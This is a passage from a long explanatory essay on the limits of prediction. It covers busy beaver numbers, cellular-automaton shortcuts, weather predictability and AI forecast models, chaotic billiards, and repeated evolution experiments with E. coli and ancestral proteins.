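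No algorithm can produce the busy beaver value for every n. If one could, you could find out whether any n-state machine halts by computing the value for n and running the machine for that many steps. If it were still running, it would never stop. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide whether a machine halts for all machines. This argument doesn't depend on computing speed. Dos Santos and colleagues point out that it applies to AI systems however sophisticated they become, since they are algorithms too.

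For six states, people have only a lower bound. The number 10↑↑3 means a tower of three tens, 10^(10^10), which has ten billion and one digits. By 2022 the bound was above 10↑↑15. Quanta Magazine (2025) notes that somebody who carved one digit of that number into every atom in the cosmos would run out of atoms before making any measurable progress. The latest record comes from June 2025, when a contributor known as mxdys found a machine that halts after more than

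10↑↑(10↑↑(10↑↑8.10))

steps. The innermost part is a tower between eight and nine tens high. Its value is the height of the next tower, and the value of that one is the height of the last. According to the bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)*, 608 six-state machines were still undecided on October 30, 2026, counting equivalent ones once.

There is an exact shortcut for simulating Antihydra, one of the undecided machines, but it doesn't settle whether the machine ever halts. Dos Santos and colleagues describe the machine's behaviour as a rule for two numbers, a and b, which start at 0 and 4. If b is even, a goes up by 2 and b becomes 3b/2 + 2. If b is odd, a goes down by 1 and b becomes 3(b + 1)/2, unless a is already 0, in which case the machine halts. The first pairs are (0, 4), (2, 8), (4, 14), (6, 23) and (5, 36).

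Each application of this rule replaces a number of machine steps roughly proportional to the square of b, and b grows by about half each time. A thousand applications, which a laptop can do instantly, therefore cover more than 10^350 steps of the machine. If b is even about as often as it is odd, a tends to rise and the machine almost certainly never halts, but nobody has proved that it doesn't. Dos Santos and colleagues used Google's Gemini models to find rules of this kind for 11 other six-state machines that nobody had analysed, and proved the rules correct with a proof checker. The rules reduce each machine to an arithmetic problem, which they did not solve.

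A mathematical proof can sometimes show that a program will never halt, which no amount of running the program could show. Dos Santos and colleagues give the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy x^n + y^n = z^n when n is greater than 2. A Turing machine can search for a counterexample and halt only if it finds one. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s, so that machine will run for ever. But as Blanchard and colleagues explain, the standard axioms of mathematics, if they are consistent, can't settle the busy beaver value for 748 states, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson conjectures that they can't settle it even for 20.

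A process with such limits can still be simulated. Mir Faizal and colleagues argued in 2025 that undecidable questions in physics rule out any simulation of the universe. Redden replies in *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) with the example of the Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid. No algorithm can decide for every starting pattern whether it will ever settle down, but a computer can run any pattern step by step without answering that question.

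### Keeping only the large-scale features

The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld offered the most direct reply to Wolfram in 2004. They asked whether an automaton that looks irreducible cell by cell might become predictable through coarse-graining, which means describing it only by its large-scale features. They replaced blocks of cells with single cells and looked for a new rule that the larger cells would obey exactly. Running the original automaton and then coarse-graining had to give the same result as coarse-graining first and then running the new rule.

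Rule 146, which produces random-looking patterns, is simple enough to check by hand. It makes a cell black when the three cells above it are 111, 100 or 001, where 1 means black. Suppose we divide the row into blocks of three cells and count a block as black only if all three cells are black. Trying the possibilities shows that three adjacent black cells can only come from five adjacent black cells in the row above, which can only come from seven in the row above that, which can only come from nine one row higher. So a block is black after three steps exactly when it and both of its neighbours were black at the start.

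The blocks follow another elementary rule, Rule 128. After t of the larger steps, a block is black only if it and the t blocks on either side were all black at the start. With this formula, anyone can calculate the blocks' colors at any later step without simulating the steps in between.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found exact coarse descriptions for 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automata. The 240 include Rule 110, which can carry out any computation, so even an automaton that powerful can have a simpler large-scale description. Zenil and colleagues object that nobody can be sure such predictions hold for every starting row and any number of steps. That seems wrong for exact descriptions, because each update depends on only a few neighbouring blocks, so a finite check covers every case.

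A better objection is that the coarse description may leave out what was interesting. From a random start under Rule 146, only one block in 32,768 is still black after six steps, so the formula soon predicts white almost everywhere and gives no detail about the cells inside each block. In other cases the coarse rule is complicated too, and someone still has to run it step by step. Zenil and colleagues report that the approach doesn't seem to reveal much about Rule 30.

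Israeli and Goldenfeld's result weakens the argument that nobody can predict what matters about an irreducible system. It fits Wolfram's idea of pockets of reducibility quite well. His own example is a fluid, whose flow physicists can describe without following its molecules. Neither Wolfram nor Israeli and Goldenfeld have a general method for finding a description that keeps the information a given person wants.

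### Storing what has happened before

HashLife, an algorithm Bill Gosper designed in 1984 for the Game of Life, loses no detail. In that game, a cell's next state depends on its eight neighbours, so no influence travels faster than one cell per step. An 8 by 8 square of cells therefore determines its central 4 by 4 cells two steps later. HashLife computes those central cells once, stores the result and looks it up whenever the same square appears again, anywhere on the grid and at any time.

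The algorithm then builds larger squares from smaller ones. To advance a 16 by 16 square, it takes nine overlapping 8 by 8 squares and looks up the centre of each after two steps. It fits these centres together into four new 8 by 8 squares and looks up their centres after another two steps. Together, these four centres form the central 8 by 8 square after four steps. Each doubling of the square's width doubles the length of the jump, so 60 doublings multiply it by about 10^18. If the pattern is regular enough, almost every square is already in the store and the jump takes very little computation.

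In a disorderly pattern, new squares keep appearing. The store fills up, and HashLife can be slower than simply running the rule.

A lookup table can speed up even Rule 30 somewhat. A row of 32 cells determines its middle 16 cells eight steps later, so a table of all 2^32 such rows, about 8.6 gigabytes, lets a computer move eight steps at a time. Jumps of 16 steps need rows of 64 cells and a table of about 74 billion gigabytes. Doubling the jump squares the number of entries, so the length of the jump grows only with the logarithm of the memory, much as the depth of a branching search grows with the logarithm of speed. HashLife avoids this limit only when most of the possible squares of cells never occur.

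### The number of steps and the speed of each

Irreducibility limits how many steps a predictor can skip, but it doesn't limit how fast the predictor can take them. A person who coloured one cell of Rule 30 every second would need about 12 days without sleep to finish the first thousand rows. A computer can do the same work in a fraction of a second without skipping any steps, so it could tell the person the last row before they had finished the second row. A fast mind can predict an irreducible process if it knows the rule and the starting state and can compute each step faster than the process carries it out.

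Physical processes are often hard to simulate because each step takes so much computation. A gram of water contains about 3 × 10^22 molecules, and simulations of molecular motion typically advance about 10^-15 seconds per step. If each step takes only 100 operations per molecule, simulating one second of the water's motion takes about 3 × 10^39 operations. A supercomputer that performs 10^18 operations per second would need around 10^14 years. The planet-sized computer in Bostrom's estimate, which performs 10^42 operations per second, could simulate about 300 grams of water in real time.

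Better hardware would change these figures greatly. At Lloyd's limit, a one-kilogram computer could simulate more than 100,000 tonnes of water in real time, but only if the simulation used a coarse description that treats molecules as simple moving bodies. In full quantum detail, by Lloyd's count, even a perfect one-kilogram computer could simulate at most one kilogram of matter in real time.

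## Weather: more computing power against a prediction horizon

A computer fast enough to simulate every molecule in the atmosphere would still need to know where the molecules were at the start. Weather stations, balloons and satellites measure the air at scattered points and with limited precision, so every forecast starts from a slightly wrong state, and the error grows because the atmosphere is chaotic.

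While an error is small, it typically grows in proportion to its own size. If it grows at a rate λ per day, a starting error δ becomes δe^(λt) after t days. Suppose the forecast is useless once the error reaches a size Δ. Setting δe^(λt) equal to Δ and solving for t gives the prediction horizon:

t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

An error takes (ln 2)/λ to double. Measuring the starting state a million times more accurately extends the forecast by (ln 10^6)/λ, or about 20 doubling times. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) describes a 1972 talk in which the meteorologist Edward Lorenz said that errors in the position and strength of large storm systems double about every three days. At that rate, the million-fold improvement would add about two months. If the errors in a single cloud doubled every hour, it would add less than a day.

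Computing power does not appear in the formula. It can help only indirectly, for example through a more detailed model.

### Lorenz's finite limit

Lorenz had already given a reason to doubt the two months in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969). He considered fluids in which large motions contain smaller ones, as a storm contains clouds and a cloud contains eddies. Errors in the small motions grow faster and spread to the larger ones. He proposed that two states of such a fluid become as different as two random states within a fixed time, however small the initial difference.

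Palmer explains the argument with the grid of a weather model, which divides the atmosphere into boxes and treats the air inside each box as uniform. In the best global models, the boxes are about 10 kilometres wide. Suppose that observations are perfect and that such a model predicts storms well for seven days. Halving the width of the boxes removes some of the error, but the remaining error is at smaller scales and grows faster. If each halving leaves error that doubles in half the time, the first halving adds only 3.5 days to the forecast, the second adds 1.75, and the total never exceeds 14 days.

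A scaling argument in ECMWF's *Upscale and downscale error growth* (2017), a set of slides from the European forecasting centre, gives a less arbitrary ratio. Let k be the number of waves per unit of length, so that small motions have a large k, and let E be the kinetic energy of the air at that k. The only way to combine the two into a time is k^(-3/2) E^(-1/2). The argument takes this as the time an error needs to spread to motions twice as large. In turbulence E falls as k^(-5/3), so the time is proportional to k^(-2/3), or to length to the power 2/3. Halving the length then multiplies the time by 2^(-2/3), or 0.63, and the gains add up to

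1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + … = 1/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7

times the first term. Starting from Palmer's seven days, the two ratios give:

| Width of boxes | Days of useful forecast, ratio 0.5 | Days of useful forecast, ratio 0.63 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 5 km | 10.5 | 11.4 |
| 2.5 km | 12.3 | 14.2 |
| 1.25 km | 13.1 | 15.9 |
| 160 m | 13.9 | 18.2 |
| Infinitely small | 14.0 | 18.9 |

A computer a million times faster could use boxes 100 times narrower in both horizontal directions and time steps 100 times shorter. With the ratio of 0.63 and perfect observations at that finer scale, this would extend the forecast from 7 days to about 18.3. A second million-fold speed-up would add half a day.

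The series converges only if E falls more slowly than k^(-3). *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* reports that the main objection to Lorenz's model is that k^(-3) fits large weather systems better than the k^(-5/3) he emphasised. With k^(-3), every halving would add the same amount of time. But aircraft measurements show a spectrum close to k^(-5/3) for motions smaller than a few hundred kilometres, and the limit comes from the smallest motions. The objection therefore affects how long the limit is more than whether it exists.

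When Palmer wrote in 2024, nobody had proved that the standard equations of fluid flow have a finite limit of this kind. Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014), in *The real butterfly effect*, found support for it in simulations and operational forecasts, though they describe the effect as intermittent. Researchers also disagree about which errors matter most in practice. Durran and Gingrich (2014), in *Atmospheric Predictability*, found that an error of a given absolute size degrades a forecast about as much at large scales as at small ones. A tiny percentage error in a large weather system can therefore outweigh the effect of any number of butterflies. *Butterfly effects*, a letter in Physics Today, goes further and argues that friction between molecules would damp out a real butterfly's flap before it could cause a tornado.

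Most estimates put the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather at around two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces that figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who used an early model in which errors doubled every five days. By the horizon formula alone, a ten-fold better measurement would have more than doubled that limit, because two weeks is fewer than three doublings and a ten-fold improvement offsets more than three. Later estimates came from more realistic models. Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that cutting today's starting errors to a tenth would allow useful forecasts for about 15 days outside the tropics. Simulations with nearly perfect starting states gave 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 within them. Averages of many forecasts, in which random errors partly cancel, have kept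 some skill for about 23 days.

### AI models and the missing butterfly

Conventional weather models solve equations for the movement of air step by step. An AI weather model uses a neural network to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead, then uses that prediction as the next input. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than conventional ones and beat the best of them on standard measures for up to ten days ahead. Leading forecasting centres have begun to use them.

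The success of AI weather models refuted an earlier argument that the weather has too many possible states to forecast from data alone. One way to forecast from data alone is to find a past day almost identical to today and see what happened next, but an often-cited estimate was that this would take 10^30 years of records. The AI models do well with about 40 years, because a network can learn how the weather changes from states that only partly resemble the present one.

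They have not removed the horizon, though. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which Pangu-Weather, an AI model introduced in 2023, gave useful forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns for 9.3 days. A forecast counts as useful here if its predicted departures from normal conditions have a correlation of at least 0.6 with the real ones.

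Pangu-Weather also fails to reproduce the rapid error growth that Lorenz described. In 2023, Tobias Selz and George Craig ran pairs of forecasts whose starting states differed by a thousandth of the usual measurement error. The small-scale differences grew very quickly in a physics-based model but not in Pangu-Weather.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute both the accuracy and the missing error growth to coarse-graining in the training data, which leaves out small and fast motions. They tested this on a simple system that Lorenz devised, with eight slow variables representing large weather patterns and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them about seven times more accurately than networks trained on the complete data. But only the networks trained on the complete data showed the fast error growth. A network can apparently learn the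 average effect of small motions on large ones without simulating the small ones, and so avoid their errors.

Pangu-Weather comes in versions with different time steps. The version with 24-hour steps stayed useful for 9.3 days. The version with one-hour steps showed error growth much more like that of a physics-based model, but it was useful for only two days. This comparison is less clean than the one with Lorenz's system because the one-hour version has to take 24 times as many steps, and each step adds some error.

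Newer AI models produce a range of possible forecasts instead of one. Chen and colleagues examined four of them and concluded that they poorly reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors. The evidence is strongest for NeuralGCM, whose forecasts began with unusually small differences at a scale of about 400 kilometres that didn't grow as quickly as they should have. In the other three models, the differences at that scale began close to their maximum size, so they had little room to grow. The evidence is also limited because all the forecasts started from a single date in June 2021.

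### A month of skill, with hindsight

The strongest challenge to the two-week limit comes from Vonich and Hakim, who used Google DeepMind's model GraphCast to look for better starting states. They ran forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020 and compared each with the weather that followed. They used the errors to calculate small changes to the starting state that would improve the forecast, and repeated this many times over longer and longer periods. The final changes were about as large as typical errors in the measured state of the atmosphere.

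On average, the new starting states reduced the error at ten days by 86 percent. Vonich and Hakim repeated the process with more precise arithmetic for 61 of the starting times. Those forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns remained useful for 27.5 days and were measurably better than the unadjusted forecasts until day 33. The researchers think the natural explanation is that the large-scale atmosphere is predictable for at least that long and that small-scale errors affect it only weakly.

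The researchers could find these starting states only because they already knew the later weather. They could adjust around ten million numbers in each state, and in a chaotic model tiny changes have large effects later, so they could choose changes that steered the simulation towards the known weather. Some of these changes may therefore have compensated for GraphCast's own faults. When the researchers ran the same starting states in Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at 21 percent on day four, compared with 62 percent for GraphCast on that day. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted information, which may explain some of the gap.

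In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast's network, which improved the forecasts about as much as adjusting the starting state had. So a better fit to the later weather can't show whether the error was in the starting state or the model. They then adjusted both, but accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. This reduced the gap between the two models' improvements from 64 percent to 10 percent. Some of the corrections to the starting state may therefore be real, although both models were trained on the same historical dataset and could share its errors.

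If Vonich and Hakim are right, large-scale weather patterns could be predicted more than two weeks ahead. Forecasters would still need better observations to find the right starting state before the weather happened.

### Berry's billiard balls

Errors grow much faster in billiards, where each collision magnifies them. In his 1978 paper *Regular and Irregular Motion*, the physicist Michael Berry calculated how soon very weak forces would make a series of collisions unpredictable. Nassim Taleb popularised the result in *The Black Swan*. According to Anecdote's *The billiard ball example* (2007), predicting a ball's ninth impact requires accounting for the gravity of a person standing by the table, and predicting the 56th requires accounting for every particle in the universe, including an electron ten billion light-years away. *AI Needs Us?*, an essay arguing that a superintelligence would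 preserve humanity, repeats both figures.

Gizmodo's *The physical limit of trick shots in billiards* and a course note from PPPL, the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, both use the electron in a different calculation, about gas molecules, whose paths become unpredictable after about 60 collisions. For the effect of the people around the table on billiard balls, Gizmodo gives six or seven collisions instead of nine.

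A rough calculation shows that both billiard figures are plausible. Each collision multiplies a ball's sideways error by about the distance to the next collision divided by the ball's diameter. For balls 57 millimetres wide and one metre apart, that is a factor of 17.5. The gravity of a 68-kilogram person one metre away moves a ball about two nanometres in a second. That error has to grow about 25 million times to reach the width of a ball, which takes six collisions. If the balls are half a metre apart and travel at one metre per second, it takes eight or nine.

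The physicist Rhett Allain got a different result when he simulated a chain of nine balls. In his *Can Your Gravitational Pull Affect Your Game of Pool?*, a person right next to the cue ball moved the last ball by only 0.019 millimetres. Allain suggests that Berry may have been wrong, or that another arrangement of balls would be more sensitive. The second explanation seems likelier, because the balls in his first example are 20 centimetres apart, and a gap that short multiplies an error only about 3.5 times.

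Better measurement extends a billiards prediction very little. AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* argues that quantum mechanics prevents anyone from setting a pinball's starting position more precisely than the diameter of an atom, about 10^-10 metres. If billiard balls are a metre apart, an error of that size ruins the prediction after about seven collisions. Because the ball is so heavy, the quantum limit is actually roughly four million times finer, about 3 × 10^-17 metres for a 165-gram ball over one second, but that extra precision adds only about five collisions.

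### Predicting the climate

A gas molecule goes through sixty collisions in about a hundred-millionth of a second, yet engineers can predict the pressure in a gas cylinder years ahead. The pressure is an average over a huge number of molecules and doesn't depend on which ones collide. The climate is predictable for a similar reason. As the PPPL note puts it, butterflies can't make it snow in New York in July. They can change which days it rains, or whether it rains six or seven times that month.

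Forecasters typically run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states, a set known as an ensemble. If 20 of them produce rain on Saturday, the chance of rain is roughly 40 percent. The spread of the forecasts also shows how predictable the atmosphere is at the moment, since the prediction horizon is longer in some weather patterns than in others. Palmer says relief agencies now send food and medicine before a flood or storm if its probability passes a threshold they chose in advance.

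Speed helps much more with sampling than with predicting the weather on a particular day. A computer that is a million times faster can run a million times as many simulations, which makes the random error in an estimated probability a thousand times smaller. It can also find events so rare that a smaller sample would probably miss them.

But more samples don't correct a faulty model. Palmer blames some of the long-term errors in climate models on the fixed formulas they use for clouds and other processes too small for the grid. Hassanzadeh and colleagues say that AI models trained on the output of detailed climate simulations can closely reproduce the simulations' main statistics. But AI weather models do poorly on extremes that have no precedent in their training data, and simplified AI models with missing variables have failed to predict how a system responds when outside conditions change.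 A warming climate brings both new extremes and changed conditions, so a million simulated summers could all contain the same error.

### Steering what nobody can predict

The mathematician John von Neumann is said to have remarked that we will predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. On this view, a prediction horizon matters less to an agent that can intervene, because it doesn't have to forecast far ahead. A pinball player can't predict where the ball will be after ten bounces, but can catch it on a flipper and aim again.

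The horizon formula shows what this requires. Suppose a controller measures a system with error δ and then waits for a time τ before correcting it. The error meanwhile grows to δe^(λτ), and it stays within the tolerated size Δ only if

τ ≤ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

The controller never needs to predict past the horizon, but it has to measure and correct the system again before each horizon runs out. For example, the tilt of a metre-long stick balanced upright on a hand doubles about every 0.18 seconds, so a tilt of a tenth of a degree becomes ten degrees in 1.2 seconds. A person can keep the stick up for minutes while watching it, but soon drops it after closing their eyes.

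According to control theory, a controller also needs at least one bit of information per doubling time for each independent direction in which errors grow. A stick has one or two such directions, but the atmosphere has an enormous number. The controller must also be able to push the system in those directions strongly enough to cancel the accumulated error.

Chaos can reduce the force needed to change the weather, because a nudge to the atmosphere grows just as an error does. A nudge made ten doubling times earlier can be about a thousand times weaker. But any unknown error of the same size will change the weather just as much, so to aim the weaker nudge, the controller has to know the state of the atmosphere about a thousand times more precisely. Without that precision, the nudge still changes the weather, but nobody can predict how. If Lorenz was right about the finite limit, no precision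 is enough to aim a nudge much more than a few weeks ahead. Steering a storm would therefore take repeated measurements and nudges, with sensors and equipment wherever the errors were growing. It is usually easier to build drains and sea walls that work whatever the weather does.

Fast thinking does help with control when errors grow faster than people can react. The tilt of a five-centimetre stick balanced on end doubles about every 0.04 seconds, or five times in a typical human reaction time of 0.2 seconds. A machine with a fast camera and motor can balance it, but it has to keep measuring the real stick because each correction depends on where the stick is at that moment. Simulation can help the machine find a good way to respond, but it can't supply those measurements in advance.

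## Laboratory replays of evolution: bacteria and ancient proteins

Weather forecasts go wrong because of initial errors too small to measure. In evolution, new accidents also occur in every generation. Mutations, which are changes in an organism's DNA, arise at random, and even a useful one can disappear by chance while only a few individuals carry it. Natural selection makes the outcome more predictable, because traits that help organisms survive and reproduce in a given environment tend to spread, whichever mutations produced them. Biologists have measured the balance between chance and selection by running evolution more than once.

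### Rewinding the tape of life

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould proposed replaying evolution as a thought experiment in his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, which is about the Burgess Shale, a bed of fossils around 500 million years old. Its animals had a much wider range of body plans than animals have today. Only a few of those lines survived, and one of them, a small creature called *Pikaia*, may have been an ancestor of all vertebrates. Gould thought survival had been something like a lottery. He imagined rewinding the tape of life to that time, erasing everything since and letting it run again. He thought evolution would then follow "a pathway radically different from the road actually taken" (quoted in Blount 2011, *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*).

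Simon Conway Morris had helped to reinterpret the same fossils and came to the opposite view. In *Evolution* (2010), he argues that convergence is so common that evolution must have surprisingly few options. Flight evolved at least twice, and possibly four times, among the theropods, the dinosaurs from which birds descend. Bacteria and archaea, two groups of single-celled organisms, independently evolved rotating motors for swimming. The theropods all started with two-legged bodies and something like feathers, which may explain much of why they evolved flight repeatedly. Conway Morris replies that bodies very like a theropod's had also evolved in an older group of reptiles.

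The philosopher John Beatty (2006), in *Replaying Life's Tape*, separated two claims that Gould had combined. The first is that chance can lead evolution to different outcomes from the same start in the same environment. The second is that the outcome depends on the start. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl fits neither claim, because it rolls to the same place at the bottom and keeps no trace of where it began. Whales do keep a trace of their four-legged ancestors, the remains of a pelvis, though they have no more use for legs than fish do.

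Beatty, in a later essay also called *Replaying Life's Tape*, argues that Gould meant evolution could turn out differently even from exactly the same starting state. Many readers equate Gould's idea with chaos, but that is a weaker claim, since it requires a slight difference at the start. Gould complained about students who repeated Laplace's view that chance is only ignorance. Experiments can't settle that dispute, because no one can put the molecules of two flasks in exactly the same positions. But researchers can start genetically identical populations in the same conditions and find out how much someone who knew the genes and the environment could have predicted.

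### Twelve flasks of bacteria

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single clone. Every day his team moves a hundredth of each culture into fresh liquid, where it grows a hundredfold over between six and seven generations. The liquid contains a little glucose, which soon runs out. Every 500 generations the team freezes samples, which it can later revive to restart evolution from almost any point.

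The twelve populations evolved alike in many ways. They all evolved faster growth on glucose and larger cells. At least three genes mutated in all twelve, though the exact mutations within a gene nearly always differed.

The liquid also contains about twelve times as many molecules of citrate as of glucose. *E. coli* can't take in citrate when oxygen is present, and biologists use this inability to help identify the species. For more than 30,000 generations, none of the populations evolved the ability to do so. After about 33,000 generations, one flask became unusually cloudy. The team suspected contamination, but the cells carried that population's genetic markers and were living on citrate. In the frozen samples from generation 31,500, citrate users already made up about 0.5 percent of the population. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reports that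 no other population had evolved the ability after more than 65,000 generations.

The delay is surprising given how many mutations had already occurred. The bacteria's DNA is about 4.6 million letters long, and each letter can change into three others, so there are about 14 million possible single-letter changes. Each population had gone through billions of mutations, and Blount estimates that every typical one-step change had occurred many times in each population. But there are about 10^14 possible pairs of single-letter changes, and only a small share of those had occurred.

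### Replays from the freezer

Blount, Lenski and their colleague Christina Borland considered two explanations. Citrate use might need one very rare mutation that was equally unlikely at any time. Or earlier mutations in that population might have made the last step more likely, in which case bacteria from later generations should succeed more often. The researchers revived clones from many points in the population's history and ran three sets of replays:

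| Method | Populations or plates | New citrate users | Earliest generation that produced one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily transfers, as in the original, for about 3,700 generations | 72 | 4 | 30,500 |
| Citrate-only plates for 59 days | 340 | 5 | 32,000 |
| Citrate-only plates for 45 days, with more cells | 2,800 | 8 | 20,000 |

All 17 successes came from generation 20,000 or later. Across these and some further tests, the researchers found no citrate users among 8.4 × 10^12 ancestral cells or among 9 × 10^12 cells from 60 clones of the first 15,000 generations.

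Because the ancestor produced no citrate-using mutants, Blount calculated that its mutation rate to citrate use is at most 3.6 × 10^-13 per cell per generation. New tests of seven later clones that had already produced such mutants once gave a rate of 6.6 × 10^-13, but that estimate rests on only two mutants, and its margin of error overlaps the ancestor's limit. The timing of the mutants is much better evidence that later clones were more likely to evolve citrate use. If clones of every age had been equally likely to do so, the chance of results so skewed towards late generations would have been less than one in 10,000.

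Even the higher rate is several hundred times lower than the usual mutation rate for a single DNA letter. So citrate use was rare and dependent on the population's history.

### What the earlier mutations did

In *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012) traced the change by sequencing 29 clones. *E. coli* already has a gene, *citT*, for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but the gene is switched off when oxygen is present. The decisive mutation duplicated a stretch of 2,933 DNA letters, which put one copy of *citT* behind a promoter (a piece of DNA that switches on the gene next to it) that works when oxygen is present.

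At first the new ability was of little use. When the researchers built the same arrangement into a clone that could not use citrate, the cells took more than 60 hours after the glucose ran out to start growing on citrate, and then grew inconsistently. In Lenski's flasks, they would have been transferred to fresh medium within a day. The arrangement still gave a competitive advantage of about 1 percent. Further mutations then improved the cells' ability to use citrate, partly by adding copies of the rearranged gene.

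The researchers call the earlier mutations "potentiating" because they made the later evolution of citrate use more likely. By generation 20,000 the population had split into three coexisting branches. In the branch that later evolved citrate use, 8 of 37 tested clones produced citrate users in the replays, compared with 4 of 152 in the other two. The team inferred that there were at least two potentiating mutations. One occurred before the branches split, since some clones in every branch could evolve citrate use and the ancestor apparently could not. The other occurred in the successful branch, which had the higher rate.

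Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, tested this by inserting the active gene directly into the ancestor and 23 later strains. They expected it to help later strains more. But it already seemed to help the ancestor by about 1 percent, close to the smallest effect they could measure. It helped by 2.4 percent in a strain that matched the first known citrate user before its decisive mutation. It harmed 11 of the 23 later strains, cutting competitive fitness by more than 20 percent in five of them.

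Leon and colleagues conclude that citrate use could have started early, but other mutants were improving so quickly on glucose that they would have driven the first weak citrate users extinct. Mutations that helped the bacteria grow on glucose then made citrate use harmful. Citrate use had a real chance only after later mutations had undone this harm and competition had slowed. On this account, potentiation depended partly on luck in avoiding or escaping genetic backgrounds where the first step towards citrate use was harmful.

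### Citrate users within weeks

In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, Minnich and Hovde (2025) reject the idea that citrate use depended on history. Their group grew *E. coli* with citrate as its only carbon source and obtained many independent citrate users within 12 to 100 generations. The group also copied Lenski's procedure but transferred the cultures weekly, and citrate users appeared after one or two transfers. The mutants had the same kind of rearrangement as Lenski's, with *citT* behind a promoter that works in oxygen.

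Minnich and Hovde attribute much of the difference to the strain. The protein that brings citrate in has to send another molecule out, usually succinate, which is also food. The group's K-12 strain can take the succinate back up, but Lenski's B strain can't without an extra mutation, because it lacks five letters in a gene called *dcuS*. Minnich and Hovde put the chance of the rearrangement at about 10^-5 and the chance of the extra mutation at 10^-9 to 10^-10. They multiply these to get about 10^-14 and point out that Lenski's experiment had produced roughly 10^14 cells by then, so on their figures luck alone would produce about one success.

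These experiments refute the idea that citrate use is nearly out of reach for *E. coli* in general. With a different strain and direct selection, citrate use evolved at least 300 times sooner. To predict how long it would take, a forecaster would have needed to know about the five missing letters and the time between transfers.

They don't explain the replays, though. All twelve of Lenski's populations inherited the same five-letter gap, so the gap can't explain why later clones succeeded more often than early ones. Direct selection can't be the whole answer either, because two of the three sets of replays also used citrate-only plates, and the ancestor produced no citrate users on them in 45 days. The multiplication is doubtful too, because it is right only if both changes had to arise together in one cell. Weak citrate users already made up 19 percent of the population by generation 32,500,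 before the population expanded, so the second mutation had many cells to arise in. The gap is itself an accident in the history of the B strain, which makes it an example of Beatty's second kind of contingency, dependence on the starting point.

Conway Morris accepts that luck decided whether the bacteria in Lenski's flask evolved to use citrate, but considers this "of only parochial relevance". Most other microbes can use citrate, and wild *E. coli* sometimes gains the ability by picking up genes from elsewhere. Citrate use was therefore very likely to evolve in some microbe, though not in this particular strain and flask.

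### Ancient proteins, evolved again

Lenski's populations all had the same founder, so the differences between them are due to chance. Measuring the effect of the founder as well requires several populations from each of several founders. With only one population per founder, differences could come from either cause. With several, the differences between populations with the same founder measure chance, and any additional difference between populations with different founders measures the effect of the founder.

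Xie, Pu and colleagues (2021), in *Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins*, did this with the BCL-2 family, proteins that help to control when animal cells die. Some members bind to two partner proteins, BID and NOXA, and others bind only to BID. The researchers inferred the sequences of ancestral proteins by comparing modern members of the family, and then made the proteins. They used four of these and two human proteins as starting points. Three of the six bound both partners and had to lose the ability to bind NOXA while still binding BID. The other three bound only BID and had to gain the ability to bind NOXA.

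The researchers put the gene for each protein into a virus that infects bacteria. The virus could produce infectious offspring only if its protein bound the required partner, and binding an unwanted partner made most of the offspring non-infectious. Each starting protein went through four separate runs of four days, or about 100 rounds of viral reproduction.

All 24 runs reached the target function, but through very different mutations. Across the runs, 100 different amino acid changes reached at least 5 percent of a population. Of these, 73 appeared in only one run, and only four appeared in runs from more than one starting protein. On average, two runs from the same starting protein differed in 78 percent of their changes, while two runs with different starting proteins but the same target differed in 92 percent.

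The step from 78 to 92 percent looks small partly because the measure cannot exceed 100 percent. Xie and colleagues also used a measure without this ceiling, the variety of sequences within and between runs. Chance increased this variety by 30 percent on average, and starting from different proteins increased it by a further 80 percent. The effect of the starting protein grew with the evolutionary distance between the proteins. Over the whole history of animals, it was about three times as large as the effect of chance.

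The researchers found out why by taking the mutations that had given one protein its new function and inserting them into others that had faced the same selection. The mutations failed to produce that function in 11 of 12 cases, and the one success was a swap between the two most similar proteins. The effect of a mutation depends on the rest of the sequence, a dependence biologists call epistasis. Epistasis also explains why activating *citT* helped some of Lenski's strains and crippled others.

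The figure of 73 in 100 probably exaggerates how unpredictable the useful changes were, since some of the mutations may have had no effect on binding. Every site that mutated in more than one run either touched the partner protein or lay on a part of the structure that did. Someone who knew the structure could therefore have guessed the region where mutations would recur, but not the specific mutations.

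Proteins with the same function can differ in which new functions they can evolve. In a further test, the team selected for proteins that bind NOXA but not BID, a combination that never arose in the family's history. The human protein MCL-1, which binds both, evolved this ability easily. Two laboratory-evolved variants of another human protein, BCL-2, also bound both, but they died out under the same selection.

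### Repeatable fitness, unrepeatable genes

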